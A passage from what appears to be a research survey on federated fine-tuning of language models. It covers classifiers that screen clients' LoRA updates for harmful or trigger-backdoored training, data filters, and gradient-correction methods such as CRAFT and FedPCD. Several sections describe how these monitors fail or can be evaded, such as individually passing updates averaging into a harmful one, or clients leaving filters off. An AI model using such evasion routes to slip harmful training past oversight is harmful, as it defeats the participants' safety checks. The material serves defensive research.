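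| Shadow variant | 77.12 / 3.20 | 51.35 / 4.10 | 96.92 / 5.17 |

In all three settings, the shadow variant restores safety to roughly what it would have been without the harmful clients, which is as much as a filter of this kind can do. On WildChat, the honest baseline is only 53.85, so nearly half the answers are unsafe even after training only on ordinary conversations, and removing the harmful clients' influence does not change that.

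Multi-Krum is an older defence that keeps the updates closest to one another and drops the rest. It does badly here, partly because it needs most of the updates in a round to come from honest clients. When the server draws three clients from ten, three of which are harmful, harmful clients outnumber honest ones in about 18% of rounds. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Multi-Krum, because it uses no labelled examples, while the classifier was trained on the same datasets used for the test (with overlapping samples removed).

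On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, the step and client variants score slightly below Multi-Krum and further below DnC, another older defence, which reached 67.12. Only the shadow variant reliably outperforms the alternatives.

The usefulness scores are noisy. Llama's score on LMSYS-Chat is lowest when no clients are harmful, which can't be a real effect of honesty, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The step variant's fall on WildChat, from 3.95 under FedAvg to 3.02, looks real because the variant scores between 2.94 and 3.20 at every share of harmful clients that Tao and colleagues tried, while the other two variants score between 3.95 and 4.48. They don't explain the fall. Wrongly flagging honest updates doesn't seem to account for it, since the variant flagged 11.75% of them in that setting and nearly as many (9.75%) when the harmful data came from a different dataset, where usefulness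 was 3.98.

### Where the classifier stops working

The classifier requires clients to start from the same LoRA matrices as the simulated clients that produced its training examples. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, then the gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ, up to a constant. Two clients with identical data but different random A matrices will therefore change B in different ways, and a classifier trained with one A can't classify updates made with another. Tao and colleagues fix the starting matrices for everyone. They think this may be hard to guarantee in practice, but a cooperative could do it by having its server distribute the matrices. The requirement is not unusual, since existing federated LoRA methods typically need updates that refer to the same base model and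 parameterisation, according to *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026).

A check on the product BA avoids the problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, used this approach on finished fine-tuned models. For each base model, they trained separate reference updates on complying with harmful requests, on refusing them and on ordinary tasks. They averaged the harmful references into one point, μ_C, and the other two kinds into another, μ_N. To score an unknown update, they found the mixture γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N closest to it, with nonnegative coefficients, and computed γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N). On four base models, the score ranked updates almost perfectly across 19 proportions of harmful training data, from none to all, with rank correlations of 0.986 or higher.

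Bao and colleagues' most useful experiment answers a doubt about Tao and colleagues' classifier. In Tao and colleagues' study, harmful and honest clients had data on different subjects, so the classifier might have learned to recognise the subject rather than the behaviour. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, and changed only whether the answers to the harmful prompts complied or refused. Their score ranked the complying model above the refusing one in about 99% of comparisons. The distinction between subject and behaviour also matters outside safety. A hospital that wants the model to refuse insurance scoring would have to train it on insurance questions, and a classifier that detects subjects would flag the hospital.

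Neither method transfers from one base model to another. The same training data leaves a different pattern in each model, so someone has to prepare new examples or references whenever the group changes its base model. This does not take much work for Bao and colleagues' method, because four to eight reference updates of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen.

In the step and client variants, Tao and colleagues respond to drift, the loss of reliability in later rounds, by freezing every client's factor after round 20. A client whose data changes in round 60 therefore keeps its factor from round 20.

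The shadow copy doesn't drift, because it is kept separate from the shared model and its learning rate stays constant. With it, the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.57% of honest updates, compared with 5% to 18% for the step variant. However, it needs about twice the memory (41 GB instead of 21 GB). The server also inspects one set of matrices and merges another, which adds the assumption that the client trained both on the same data. If the client didn't, the inspection is uninformative. *FedLNS* (2026) points out that a server sees the updates clients return but can't directly verify the data and training procedure behind them.

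### New kinds of harm

*Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the shadow approach to training that moves through several subjects, since harmful updates may look different in each. The experiments used the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same setup of ten clients, three of them harmful, but trained for 100 rounds on each of four subjects in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, deception about property and identity, and digital security.

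They retrain the classifier at the start of each stage on labelled updates of the new kind. Retraining could make it forget the earlier kinds, so they identify the directions in its inputs that mattered before, collect them as the columns of a matrix U, and remove from each change D to the classifier's weights the part that lies along them:

$$D' = D - (D\,U)\,U^{\top}$$

This is the projection described earlier for correcting an update. Here it protects the classifier's old knowledge instead of a principal's values.

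Ma and colleagues also weight each part of the model separately. For every module *m* that LoRA changes, the server keeps a record of the usual size and direction of updates. If D_{i,m} measures how far client *i*'s update departs from that record, and s_i is the client's safety score, the server multiplies that part of the update by

$$g_{i,m} = e^{-\lambda (1 - s_i)\, D_{i,m}}$$

A client with a perfect safety score has g = 1 however unusual its update is, so it keeps its full influence. With λ = 1, for example, a client with a score of 0.5 and a departure of 2 keeps 37% of its change to that module. The server discards the remaining 63% instead of redistributing it among the other clients, so the overall change is smaller. This removes the oddity in Tao and colleagues' formula where objections to every client cancel out.

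After all four stages, the full method's average MD-Judge score was 95.98, compared with 95.34 for the shadow variant and 52.62 for FedAvg. The 0.64-point lead over the shadow variant is small given the added complexity, and removing either new component lowered the final score by less than 0.4 points. The lead was larger after the first stage (92.31 against 48.25) and the third (87.57 against 83.37), but the first-stage gap disappeared when Ma and colleagues ran the stages in a different order.

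Although the method is designed to prevent forgetting, the classifier's accuracy on earlier kinds of harm had dropped by 6.53 points at the end, compared with 1.07 for the shadow variant. Its accuracy had further to fall, since it averaged 98.55% on each kind just after learning it, against 91.44% for the shadow variant. It still finished with the higher average over all four kinds. When the kinds were learned in the other order, it forgot nothing and the shadow variant lost 10.55 points. Two orders are too few to establish which method forgets less. Ma and colleagues do not measure usefulness, so it is unclear whether their method shares the step variant's problem.

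In Bao and colleagues' most encouraging result, the classifier recognised harmful updates on discrimination and interpersonal harm, a kind it had never seen, with 96.60% accuracy and no further training. The shadow variant reached 77.17%. A group might therefore not need labelled examples of everything it wants to exclude. But all five kinds of harm have the same form, a harmful request and an answer that complies. Their score fell below chance on a different form, models that produce toxic text only when a trigger phrase is present. It was 0.232, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding reference updates of the new kind raised it to 0.721. Insurance scoring is probably at least as far from the original form, because a model that does it well gives competent answers to ordinary-looking questions.

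### Filtering the data before training

All these methods evaluate an update after it has been computed. A contributor can instead check its data before training, while the data is still text that a person or a language model can read. This also solves a problem with Yoon's filter, which has to find the objectionable part of a gradient. If the contributor removes the objectionable examples first, it doesn't have to edit the gradient it computes from the rest.

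Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, tested a safety filter with 20 clients, each holding 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 30% of which had unacceptable answers. Five clients took part in each of 50 rounds. The filter is Llama Guard 3, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The server fine-tunes it on 20,000 labelled answers and sends it to the clients, who run it on their own data.

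Before that fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 caught 0.5% of the unacceptable answers. The labels came from a dataset of sensitive questions whose makers count biased or speculative answers as unacceptable, and Llama Guard 3's criteria are evidently different. After fine-tuning, it caught 73.7%, but only 56.7% of the answers it flagged were unacceptable. For a typical client, this means it removed about 220 of 300 bad answers and about 170 of 700 good ones. The share of bad answers in the data fell from 30% to about 13%.

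The filter had a modest effect on the finished model. Before federated training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmless answers to 99.6% of AdvBench requests. Training on the unfiltered data lowered this to 72.5%. With the filter, it was 81.2%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 2.7 to 2.4. These figures probably overstate the model's safety, because Noh and Baek count an answer as harmless if it contains certain phrases. Tao and colleagues used a similar phrase test alongside MD-Judge. For Llama trained with three harmful clients, 51.73% of answers passed the phrase test but only 14.81% passed MD-Judge.

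Noh and Baek did much better by repairing the combined model after each round. The server applies Constitutional AI, which trains the model on revised versions of bad answers and teaches it to prefer these to the originals. This raised the AdvBench score to 96.2% and the MT-Bench score to 5.8, close to the original model's 6.8. Adding the data filter hardly changed the AdvBench result but raised the score on another safety test, in which the model picks the safer of two answers, from 57.3% to 63.7%. To save time, the server takes only 50 training steps per round, which last about three minutes on four large processors, compared with 80 minutes for a full pass over the data. Even so, the repairs take longer over the whole run than the federated training itself.

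In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a filter small enough to run on a phone. They trained a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. Each client runs the classifier on every prompt before training. When it flags a prompt, the client keeps the example but makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and marks the original answer as the one to avoid.

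The experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B with ten clients, two per round, and about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. The original model complied with 10.8% of AdvBench requests. Training on the unfiltered data raised this to 30.8%. Discarding the flagged examples lowered it only to 25.6%, while rewriting them lowered it to 14.0%. The model trained on the rewritten examples refused 5.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 7.2% for the original.

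Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. This is fair for school mathematics, where the model scored 55.4% with the filter and 56.8% when trained only on clean data. But the loss was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Harmful data cut that score from 45.8% to 33.9%, and the filter raised it only to 38.9%, recovering less than half of the loss.

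The advantage of rewriting over discarding is relevant to Yoon's cooperative. Members B and C stayed silent in the earlier example, but a member that trains on refusals sends an update that works against the contributions it objects to. The hospital could send examples of the model declining to score insurance applicants, which would partly counteract the insurer's examples. The hospital would be paid for this only if refusals earn credit on the shared validation set.

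Filtering at the source depends on clients being honest. Zhu and colleagues assume that clients have harmful data without knowing it, for example in old chat logs or private e-mails, and are willing to run the filter. A client that wants the harmful behaviour can leave the filter off, and the server would have no direct way to know. Everyone must also trust the filter's builder, who decides what counts as harmful. A classifier on the server doesn't rely on clients' cooperation in the same way, except partly in the shadow variant. However, clients have to let the server see their individual updates, which secure aggregation would prevent. The two approaches guard against different failures, so a group could sensibly use both.

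### One classifier for each principal

Every system so far uses a single definition of harm. If ten principals each had their own definition, the simplest extension would be to give each principal a separate classifier and have every classifier score every update, which amounts to all-profile screening.

Screening updates against several stakeholders' values can only work if different values leave different marks on an update. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. Paul reversed people's preferences between pairs of answers and used them to train 14 LoRA updates, eight to prefer the more harmful answer and six to prefer the less helpful one, with otherwise identical settings. A simple classifier told the two groups apart without a mistake, though the test set contained only five updates.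 The classifier was useless on updates made by a different method, ranking all of them as healthier than every update it had been trained to classify as bad. Those updates also left the model unable to write coherent text, so the failure may not matter much, but it does suggest that a classifier can pick up the marks of a training method along with those of a value.

Each principal would also need labelled updates, which take more work to produce than labelled sentences because someone has to fine-tune the model on the objectionable material and save the resulting update. A hospital that rejects insurance scoring would have to assemble insurance-scoring data, train models to do insurance scoring, and repeat the work for the next base model. Ma and colleagues set aside about 14,000 question-and-answer pairs for this purpose, or some 2,800 for each kind of harm. Such data already exist for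 common harms, but a small principal with an unusual objection would have to write its own.

False alarms also become more likely as classifiers are added. If each of ten classifiers wrongly flags 10% of honest updates, which is typical of the step variant, and their errors are independent, 65% of honest updates will trigger at least one. At the shadow variant's rate of about half a percent, the figure is 5%. The group must also choose how to combine the ten factors into one. If it multiplies them, ten factors of 0.8 give an update a combined factor of 0.11, and a few strict principals can push the average below the skipping threshold round after round, so that the model never changes. If it averages them, an update that one principal scores 0 and the other nine score 1 still gets a factor of 0.9.

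Training one classifier on everyone's pooled labels amounts to holding a vote that nobody agreed to. When principals disagree about whether an update is harmful, a well-fitted classifier of this type outputs roughly the share of "harmful" labels. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags an update only if at least eight of the ten principals object. If only the hospital objected, the update would pass because the insurer and the eight indifferent members would outvote the hospital.

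Such disagreements will be common. Noh and Baek give the example of a user who asks whether to buy a company's shares now and receives a strong recommendation with no mention of risk. They would count that answer as potentially unacceptable, but a brokerage might consider it good service. The failure of Llama Guard 3 before fine-tuning shows how much two reasonable definitions of unacceptable content can differ. A cooperative that adopted an off-the-shelf filter would be adopting its makers' values, and might not notice, because the filter would run without errors and flag almost nothing.

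Removing the direction in a principal's classifier, *a*, from an update could leave the harmful behaviour in place. This direction describes how harmful updates differ from harmless ones in the first layer's B matrices, but the behaviour may depend on changes elsewhere in the model. Bao and colleagues also found that, for three of their four base models, the harmful direction under LoRA training was almost perpendicular to the one under full-parameter training. The direction that identifies a behaviour under one training method is therefore evidently not the only one that produces it.

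### Judging contributions one at a time

Even a perfect labeller would miss some problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues also found that individually harmless contributions can be harmful when combined.

Something similar can happen with Tao and colleagues' score. If every update satisfies a linear constraint, so does their average, but this guarantee fails here because the classifier first scales every update to the same length. Suppose a model has two parameters, the harmful direction lies along the first, and the classifier flags any update whose cosine with that direction is above 0.8. Two honest clients send (1, 1) and (1, −1), which both have a cosine of 0.71 and pass. Their second components happen to cancel, so the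 average is (1, 0), which points exactly in the harmful direction.

The obvious remedy is to score the averaged update as well, which takes almost no extra computation. However, the classifier has seen only individual updates, so it would need labelled examples of averaged ones, and a bad score would not show whose contribution to reduce. The server could also test the combined model with questions after each round and undo any round that made the answers worse. Constitutional AI, as Noh and Baek use it, is less exposed to the problem because it retrains the combined model regardless of the cause, but it needs a single list of principles that every member can accept.

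## Correcting the combined update so that no participant is harmed

A server can also correct the combined update by calculation, without a list of principles that every member accepts. The server takes one direction from each participant and looks for a shared update that stays close to a sensible starting point and moves against none of those directions. CRAFT (May 2026) and FedPCD (October 2026) both do this. They protect the model's performance on each client's data, which is narrower than protecting a client's values, but the same calculation could protect a value if someone supplied a direction for it.

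### Finding the nearest harmless update

A client's update u_i is an arrow from the current parameters to the client's preferred ones. A small step along the shared update d lowers the client's loss if the angle between d and u_i is less than 90° (a positive inner product) and raises it if the angle is more than 90° (a negative one). The requirement ⟨u_i, d⟩ ≥ 0 therefore allows only directions on one side of a plane. Each further client adds a plane, and the directions on the permitted side of all the planes form the feasible region.

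Suppose two clients send the updates (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) and hold 80% and 20% of the data. FedAvg combines these into the weighted average (0.68, 0.16). The inner product of this average with the second client's update is −0.28, so the average harms the second client. To avoid harming the first client, the combined update's first component must be at least zero. To avoid harming the second, its second component must be at least 0.75 times the first. The updates that meet both conditions form a wedge 53° wide, and the average lies outside it.

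The closest point in the wedge comes from the projection formula for correcting an update. The server adds 0.28 times the second client's update and gets (0.512, 0.384). The second client now breaks even to a first approximation. The first client's progress falls from 0.68 to 0.512, so protecting a client with a fifth of the data costs the other a quarter of its progress. (This calculation uses a strictness of zero and leaves all lengths as they are. FedPCD normally does neither.)

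### Gradient surgery and CRAFT

The ideas behind both methods existed by 2020. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad for models that learn several tasks at once. When two tasks' gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes the part of each that opposes the other, then combines the results. Projection-based constrained policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method from the same year, improves a system's reward and then moves the system to the nearest behaviour that stays within a limit, such as a cap on unsafe actions.

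In the example, PCGrad changes the two updates to (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and their average with the same weights is (0.512, 0.544). This is a larger correction than necessary, because PCGrad edits each update before averaging and never checks whether the original average would have harmed anyone. With three or more tasks, the order of the edits also matters, since making a gradient compatible with one task can bring it back into conflict with another, so PCGrad shuffles the order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses.

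CRAFT replaces the series of edits with a single calculation. It scales each client's update to length 1, giving û_i, and requires

$$\langle \hat u_i, d\rangle = p_i \quad \text{for every participating client } i$$

where p_i is the client's share of the round's data. A network has far more parameters than the round has clients, so normally infinitely many updates satisfy these equations. CRAFT picks the one closest to *r*, the previous round's shared update scaled to length 1:

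$$d = r + U^{\dagger}(p - Ur)$$

The rows of the matrix U are the scaled client updates, so p − Ur lists how far the old update r misses each client's target. Multiplying these gaps by the pseudoinverse U† gives the smallest change to r that closes them all. The server computes this change separately for each layer of the network.

In the two-client example, the equations have only one solution, (0.8, 0.85). This is 1.56 times as long as PCGrad's update and has the same direction, because the two clients' updates are equally long. If one client's update were longer, PCGrad's direction would shift further towards it, but CRAFT's would not. CRAFT also handles larger groups differently and uses the previous round.

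| Rule | Shared update | Inner product with first client | Inner product with second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.68 | −0.28 |
| Smallest correction | (0.512, 0.384) | 0.512 | 0 |
| PCGrad, same weights | (0.512, 0.544) | 0.512 | 0.128 |
| CRAFT's equations | (0.8, 0.85) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

CRAFT reuses the previous round's update and changes it only along directions that the current clients' updates span, so any component perpendicular to all of those updates carries over. This matters for screening because that component can include changes that came from a client who is now absent and that no current client's update supports.

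*CRAFT* reports a test in which 1,000 clients, 100 of them active per round, trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. CRAFT's average accuracy across clients was 80.6%, compared with 35.6% for FedAvg and 52.5% for the best competing method. For the worst-served tenth of clients, its average was 47.9%, compared with 1.5% for FedAvg and at most 14.9% for any other method. The lead was larger with a 110-layer network (81.8% against 46.8% for the runner-up) and smaller on handwritten characters (70.6% against 65.5%). It was also smaller on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a simpler network (72.2% against 66.7%), where CRAFT only tied for the best result on the worst-served tenth.

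Conflict between clients can't explain most of CRAFT's lead over FedAvg on the 20-layer network. When the researchers made the clients' data much more similar, FedAvg's accuracy rose only from 35.6% to 39.0%, while CRAFT's stayed at about 81%. FedAvg was evidently training slowly for some other reason. CRAFT scales its directions to a standard length and keeps momentum from earlier rounds, and both would help a slow run even without conflict between clients. Without the previous round's update, CRAFT's accuracy fell to 69.8%.

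### FedPCD and its strictness setting

An equation is stricter than protection requires, because it limits a client's progress as well as guaranteeing it. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) gives the example of three clients whose preferred directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and halfway between them. If all three must make exactly the same progress, no update works, because any update that meets the first two clients' targets exceeds the third's by about 41%. Nobody would object to this excess, and a rule that sets only minimums allows it.

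FedPCD sets minimums. It also starts from the current average instead of the previous round's update. If û_0 is the FedAvg average scaled to length 1, the server solves

$$\min_{d}\ \tfrac12\lVert d-\hat u_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \hat u_i, d\rangle \ge \tau \ \text{ for every client } i$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves reliably. The solution is the average plus a nonnegative multiple of the update of each client whose minimum would otherwise be missed. If the average already meets every minimum, it is unchanged. The server then rescales the result to the average's length.

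The strictness τ sets the minimum progress each client must make. At τ = 0 the update must not work against any client, and at positive τ it must move in every client's favour. Raising a positive τ can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, because any update that favours every client can be lengthened until it meets the new minimum. Raising τ does change the direction of the rescaled update, turning it away from the average and towards the direction that does most for the client who gains least. At large τ, a client with 20 records therefore counts nearly as much as one with 20,000.

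Most clients are absent from any given round, and a correction based only on those present can harm the rest. FedPCD therefore stores each client's latest update for ten rounds and adds a constraint for it. With 100 clients, this raises the number of protected clients from 5 to about 43 when 5% take part in each round, and from 10 to about 69 when 10% do. The stored updates are not included in the average that the correction starts from.

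### How strict the protection should be

Irshaid and colleagues tested FedPCD with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They split the pictures among clients at three levels of unevenness, used 5% or 10% of clients in each round, and repeated every run with five random seeds. In the most uneven split, most clients hold only a few kinds of picture. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for the worst-served tenth of clients in two settings with 5% participation.

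| Method | CIFAR-10, most uneven | CIFAR-100, mildly uneven |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 18.74 | 12.72 |
| CRAFT | 31.96 | 21.66 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.005 | 52.85 | 22.36 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.01 | 52.88 | 22.28 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.02 | 52.40 | 23.89 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.05 | 44.44 | 26.89 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.075 | 42.25 | 26.24 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.1 | 42.72 | 24.77 |

On CIFAR-10, a strict setting of τ lowers accuracy by about ten points for the clients it is meant to protect. When clients hold very different data, guaranteeing progress for all of them moves the update far from the average, partly towards directions that are ten rounds old. On CIFAR-100 with mildly uneven data, the clients mostly agree, so stricter guarantees do less harm, and they help until τ reaches about 0.05. A group therefore can't choose τ once and keep it. Irshaid and colleagues suggest varying it by client or by round but have not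 tested this.

FedPCD protected the weakest clients without lowering average accuracy. Its average accuracy was higher than that of all ten competing methods in all 18 settings, and its accuracy on the worst-performing tenth of clients was highest in 17. These counts use the best of the six values of τ for each setting, while the competing methods had one tuned configuration per dataset. With τ fixed at 0.02, FedPCD still had the highest average in all 18 settings, but it led on the worst tenth in 15. On CIFAR-10 with the most uneven data, it also matched FedAvg's final accuracy by round 110 of 500.

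Nearly all of the benefit comes from the memory. On CIFAR-10 with the most uneven data and 10% taking part, the researchers removed one component at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.47 | 29.93 |
| FedPCD without memory | 59.26 | 29.65 |
| FedPCD with memory, τ = 0 | 74.31 | 57.55 |
| Full FedPCD, τ = 0.01 | 74.84 | 58.03 |

This makes sense because the average includes each participant's own update and so seldom opposes it strongly. The absent clients are the ones that need protection. The comparison also suggests that the gain comes from avoiding harm to them, with very little coming from the extra progress that a positive τ requires. However, the correction adds absent clients' old updates to the average, so FedPCD may benefit partly from the wider range of data, much as if more clients had taken part.

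A cooperative that adopted either method would also have to screen out unacceptable contributors first, because both methods treat every client's update as serving a legitimate interest. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, three of ten clients trained the model to answer harmful requests. If FedPCD were used in that setting, it would guarantee those three some progress towards their goal, and would continue to do so for ten rounds after they left.

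### When no correction exists

Two clients whose updates point in exactly opposite directions can't both make progress. Suppose they send (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and hold 80% and 20% of the data. With any positive τ, FedPCD's problem has no solution. With τ = 0, a harmless update must leave the first parameter unchanged, although in a larger model the other parameters could still change. CRAFT's equations have no solution either, but the pseudoinverse returns the closest compromise, (0.3, 0). This harms the second client, and the result gives no indication that the protection has failed.

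With three or more clients, there may also be no direction that benefits all of them even if no two updates are exactly opposed. This happens, for example, when three updates point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. In general, no direction benefits every client if the updates can be multiplied by nonnegative weights, not all zero, so that they sum to zero.

*CRAFT* treats such cases as degenerate because a hundred updates from different datasets will almost never cancel exactly in a space of several hundred thousand dimensions. That assumption is reasonable for data, but it doesn't hold well for values. If an insurer wants the model to improve at insurance scoring and a hospital wants it not to, and both measure this with the same test questions, their directions are exact opposites by construction.

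Nearly opposed updates also cause problems. If two clients of equal size send updates of length 1 that are 174° apart, every direction that helps both equally is at least 87° from each. CRAFT's equations then require a shared update of length 9.6 (ignoring the previous round), whereas the plain average has a length of 0.05. FedPCD keeps the length at 0.05, so both clients make almost no progress.

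The convergence theorems assume that these problems don't occur. Irshaid and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the shared loss falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. They assume that the quadratic program has a solution in every round, and that the angle between the shared update and each client's update always stays below 90° by some fixed margin. They also assume that all clients take part in every round, that nobody uses random batches of data, and that the server keeps no memory. The theorems therefore don't cover the experiments with 5% and 10% participation, or the server memory that accounted for most of the benefit in them.

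The theorem's assumption about angles is strong. If it holds forever, every client's gradient shrinks to zero, so training approaches a model that no client's gradient would change. Such a model may exist for clients with different datasets but the same task, but not for the two camps in Sattler and colleagues' example, who disagree about whether glasses are attractive, so for them the assumption must eventually fail. Irshaid and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish that such a model exists. A group with a real conflict would need another plan for the rounds in which the calculation fails, such as freezing part of the model or letting some participants leave.

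### Rejecting or correcting an update

Correction can preserve far more of an update than rejection does, as it did in the three-member cooperative, where rejection stopped training entirely. An idealised calculation, which uses no data from a real system, illustrates how large the difference can be.

Suppose each of *m* principals permits only the updates on one side of a plane, and the planes are oriented independently of one another and of the update. The update has a 50% chance of being on the permitted side of each plane, so it passes all of them with probability 2^(−m). For ten principals that is 1 in 1,024, so a cooperative that rejected every failing update would learn almost nothing.

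Suppose the cooperative corrects the update instead, and assume for simplicity that the *m* protected directions are perpendicular to one another in a model with *d* parameters. A randomly oriented update has on average 1/d of its squared length along any one direction, and it opposes about half of the protected directions. Correction therefore removes m/(2d) of its squared length on average, which is very little in a large model. For ten principals and a million parameters, it is 0.0005%.

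Real conflicts between values are not random, which changes both results. Principals often share objections. If all ten forbid the same thing, half of all random updates pass, and rejection wastes far fewer updates than the formula predicts. If two principals want opposite things, no update that affects the issue passes.

The lack of randomness harms correction more, because a forbidden skill often overlaps with a wanted one. For example, insurance scoring overlaps with predicting who will fall ill. If the cosine between a hospital's update and the direction it wants to protect is −0.9, correction removes 81% of the update's squared length, which shortens it by more than half.

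FedPCD's experiments show that real updates are far from random, even without any conflict of values. Its network for CIFAR-10 has about 620,000 parameters. If the clients' updates had random directions, correcting for 69 of them would remove about 0.006% of the average's squared length and could hardly have affected training. But the correction with τ = 0 raised average accuracy by almost 17 points, so the averages must have strongly and often opposed absent clients' updates.

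### Replacing the client's gradient with a value

When two hospitals send nearly identical updates but disagree about selling to insurers, CRAFT and FedPCD detect no conflict, and neither protects the hospital that objects.

To protect a value, the server needs the gradient of a measure of it, such as the model's score on a set of insurance questions or the gap in accuracy between two groups of patients. It can then solve the same quadratic program with the direction that reduces the violation in place of the client's update. The principal could compute this direction on its own machines without revealing its test questions. The method amounts to all-profile screening of the combined update with one constraint per principal. For most values the natural strictness would be zero, since a principal who wants the model to stay bad at insurance scoring doesn't need it to get worse every round.

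Neither CRAFT nor FedPCD has tested this. The closest evidence comes from *FEDSGM* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2026), which enforces a measured constraint by switching between two training objectives. At the start of each round, the participating clients evaluate the constraint on the current model and each send the server a single number. If the average is within a tolerance ε, they all train on the ordinary loss for that round; otherwise, they all train to reduce the violation. Abrupt switching can make the model oscillate around the limit, so in a softer version clients mix the two gradients in proportions that depend on how far the model exceeds it.

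Upadhyay and colleagues prove that if the loss and the constraint are both convex (bowl-shaped), the average of the models from the loss-training rounds violates the constraint by at most ε. When every client takes part, quadrupling the number of rounds allows ε to be halved. The model can still break the constraint during training, which may be acceptable if the constraint is a fairness target but not if a principal wants the model never to learn something. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, which are not convex. A revised version of the work proves a weaker result for some non-convex losses but still requires a convex constraint.

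The revised version also shows that measuring the constraint is itself difficult. In one test on breast cancer records, the clients had to minimise errors on one class of cases while keeping the loss on the other class below a limit. Only 6 of 20 clients reported in each round, and each used one example. The measurements were so noisy that plain switching did not meet the limit within the available rounds, but switching did meet it when the server combined measurements from successive rounds. In a second test, on census records, the constraint limited the difference between a neural network's average predictions for two groups. Plain switching was too conservative. Combining measurements again fixed the problem, and the results were close to those of a run on pooled data with full information.

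FEDSGM has one constraint for the whole group, usually an average over clients, which might give an individual principal little protection. Suppose ten clients each want their own measure to be at most zero. Nine are at −0.02 and one is at 0.15. The average is −0.003, so training continues without correcting the violation. A principal with an unusual objection needs its own constraint, as in FedPCD, or a rule based on the largest violation instead of the average.

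### Why small steps matter

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a real update is larger. In the two-client example, suppose the second client's loss is half the squared distance to its target, (−0.6, 0.8), so the loss starts at 0.5. The uncorrected average raises this loss to 1.024. The corrected update, which is supposed to leave the client no worse off, still raises it to 0.705. The corrected update moves at a right angle to the direction of the target, so a step of any size ends further from the target.

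Smaller steps reduce the error quickly. A step one tenth as long raises the loss by 0.002, and ten such steps, with the correction recalculated each time, raise it by about 0.02 instead of 0.205. A positive strictness also gives some margin. With τ = 0.1 and no normalisation, the update becomes (0.452, 0.464), and the second client's loss falls as long as the server takes less than about 48% of the full step.

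Irshaid and colleagues state that FedPCD protects a client's direction but doesn't guarantee that the client's loss will fall in every round. They derive how small the server's step must be for the loss to fall, and this limit is proportional to the size of the client's gradient. A client that is nearly satisfied has a small gradient, so it is the easiest to harm.

Small steps conflict with federated averaging, which saves communication by combining many local steps into one large update. FedPCD's experiments used one pass over each client's data per round, and its behaviour with more local training is unknown. To protect a value reliably, a cooperative would probably have to communicate more often, or measure the value again after each step and shorten the step if the value got worse.

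### Filtering examples against a consensus

Researchers have also used gradient surgery to train language models on human preferences, where conflicts between gradients can reflect cultural differences. In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models in ten languages at once. They computed a running average gradient for each language, used PCGrad to remove conflicts between these averages, and summed the results to get a consensus direction. They then scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the consensus, and kept the best-matching half in each language. The examples were pairs of answers that the model had written and ranked itself.

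The filter improved the models' answers, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. After five rounds, GPT-4o preferred the trained Llama 3 8B model's answers to the original model's 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% without the filter and 66.3% with random filtering. Results also improved in four languages that Llama supports poorly, including Latvian and Slovak. Training took only about 10% longer with the filter.

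The examples the filter rejected are more troubling. One was a Chinese prompt for a description of a special-occasion dinner. The preferred answer described a family reunion with dumplings made to a grandmother's secret recipe, and the other a fantasy banquet with roast beef. Li and colleagues accept that this data is valid, and explain that it conflicts with a Western-centred consensus that English data often dominates. In another example, the preferred answer used English puns, which don't carry over to other languages.

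Discarding such examples is reasonable for ConGrad's purpose, which is to teach the model what transfers between languages. But it is the opposite of what respecting several principals requires, because ConGrad drops a participant's examples when they oppose the shared direction, whereas FedPCD changes the shared update. The harm wouldn't show up in the win rate, since a judge that compares general answer quality has no particular reason to mark the model down for now giving a Chinese user roast beef.

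## Letting each group score the model's answers

Most value profiles apply to text, while the classifiers and corrections described so far work on gradients and parameters. Some federated systems avoid this mismatch by having each group score the model's answers. The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the parameters, so nobody has to identify values directly from gradients or parameters.

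### Rewards from several groups

These systems use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point:

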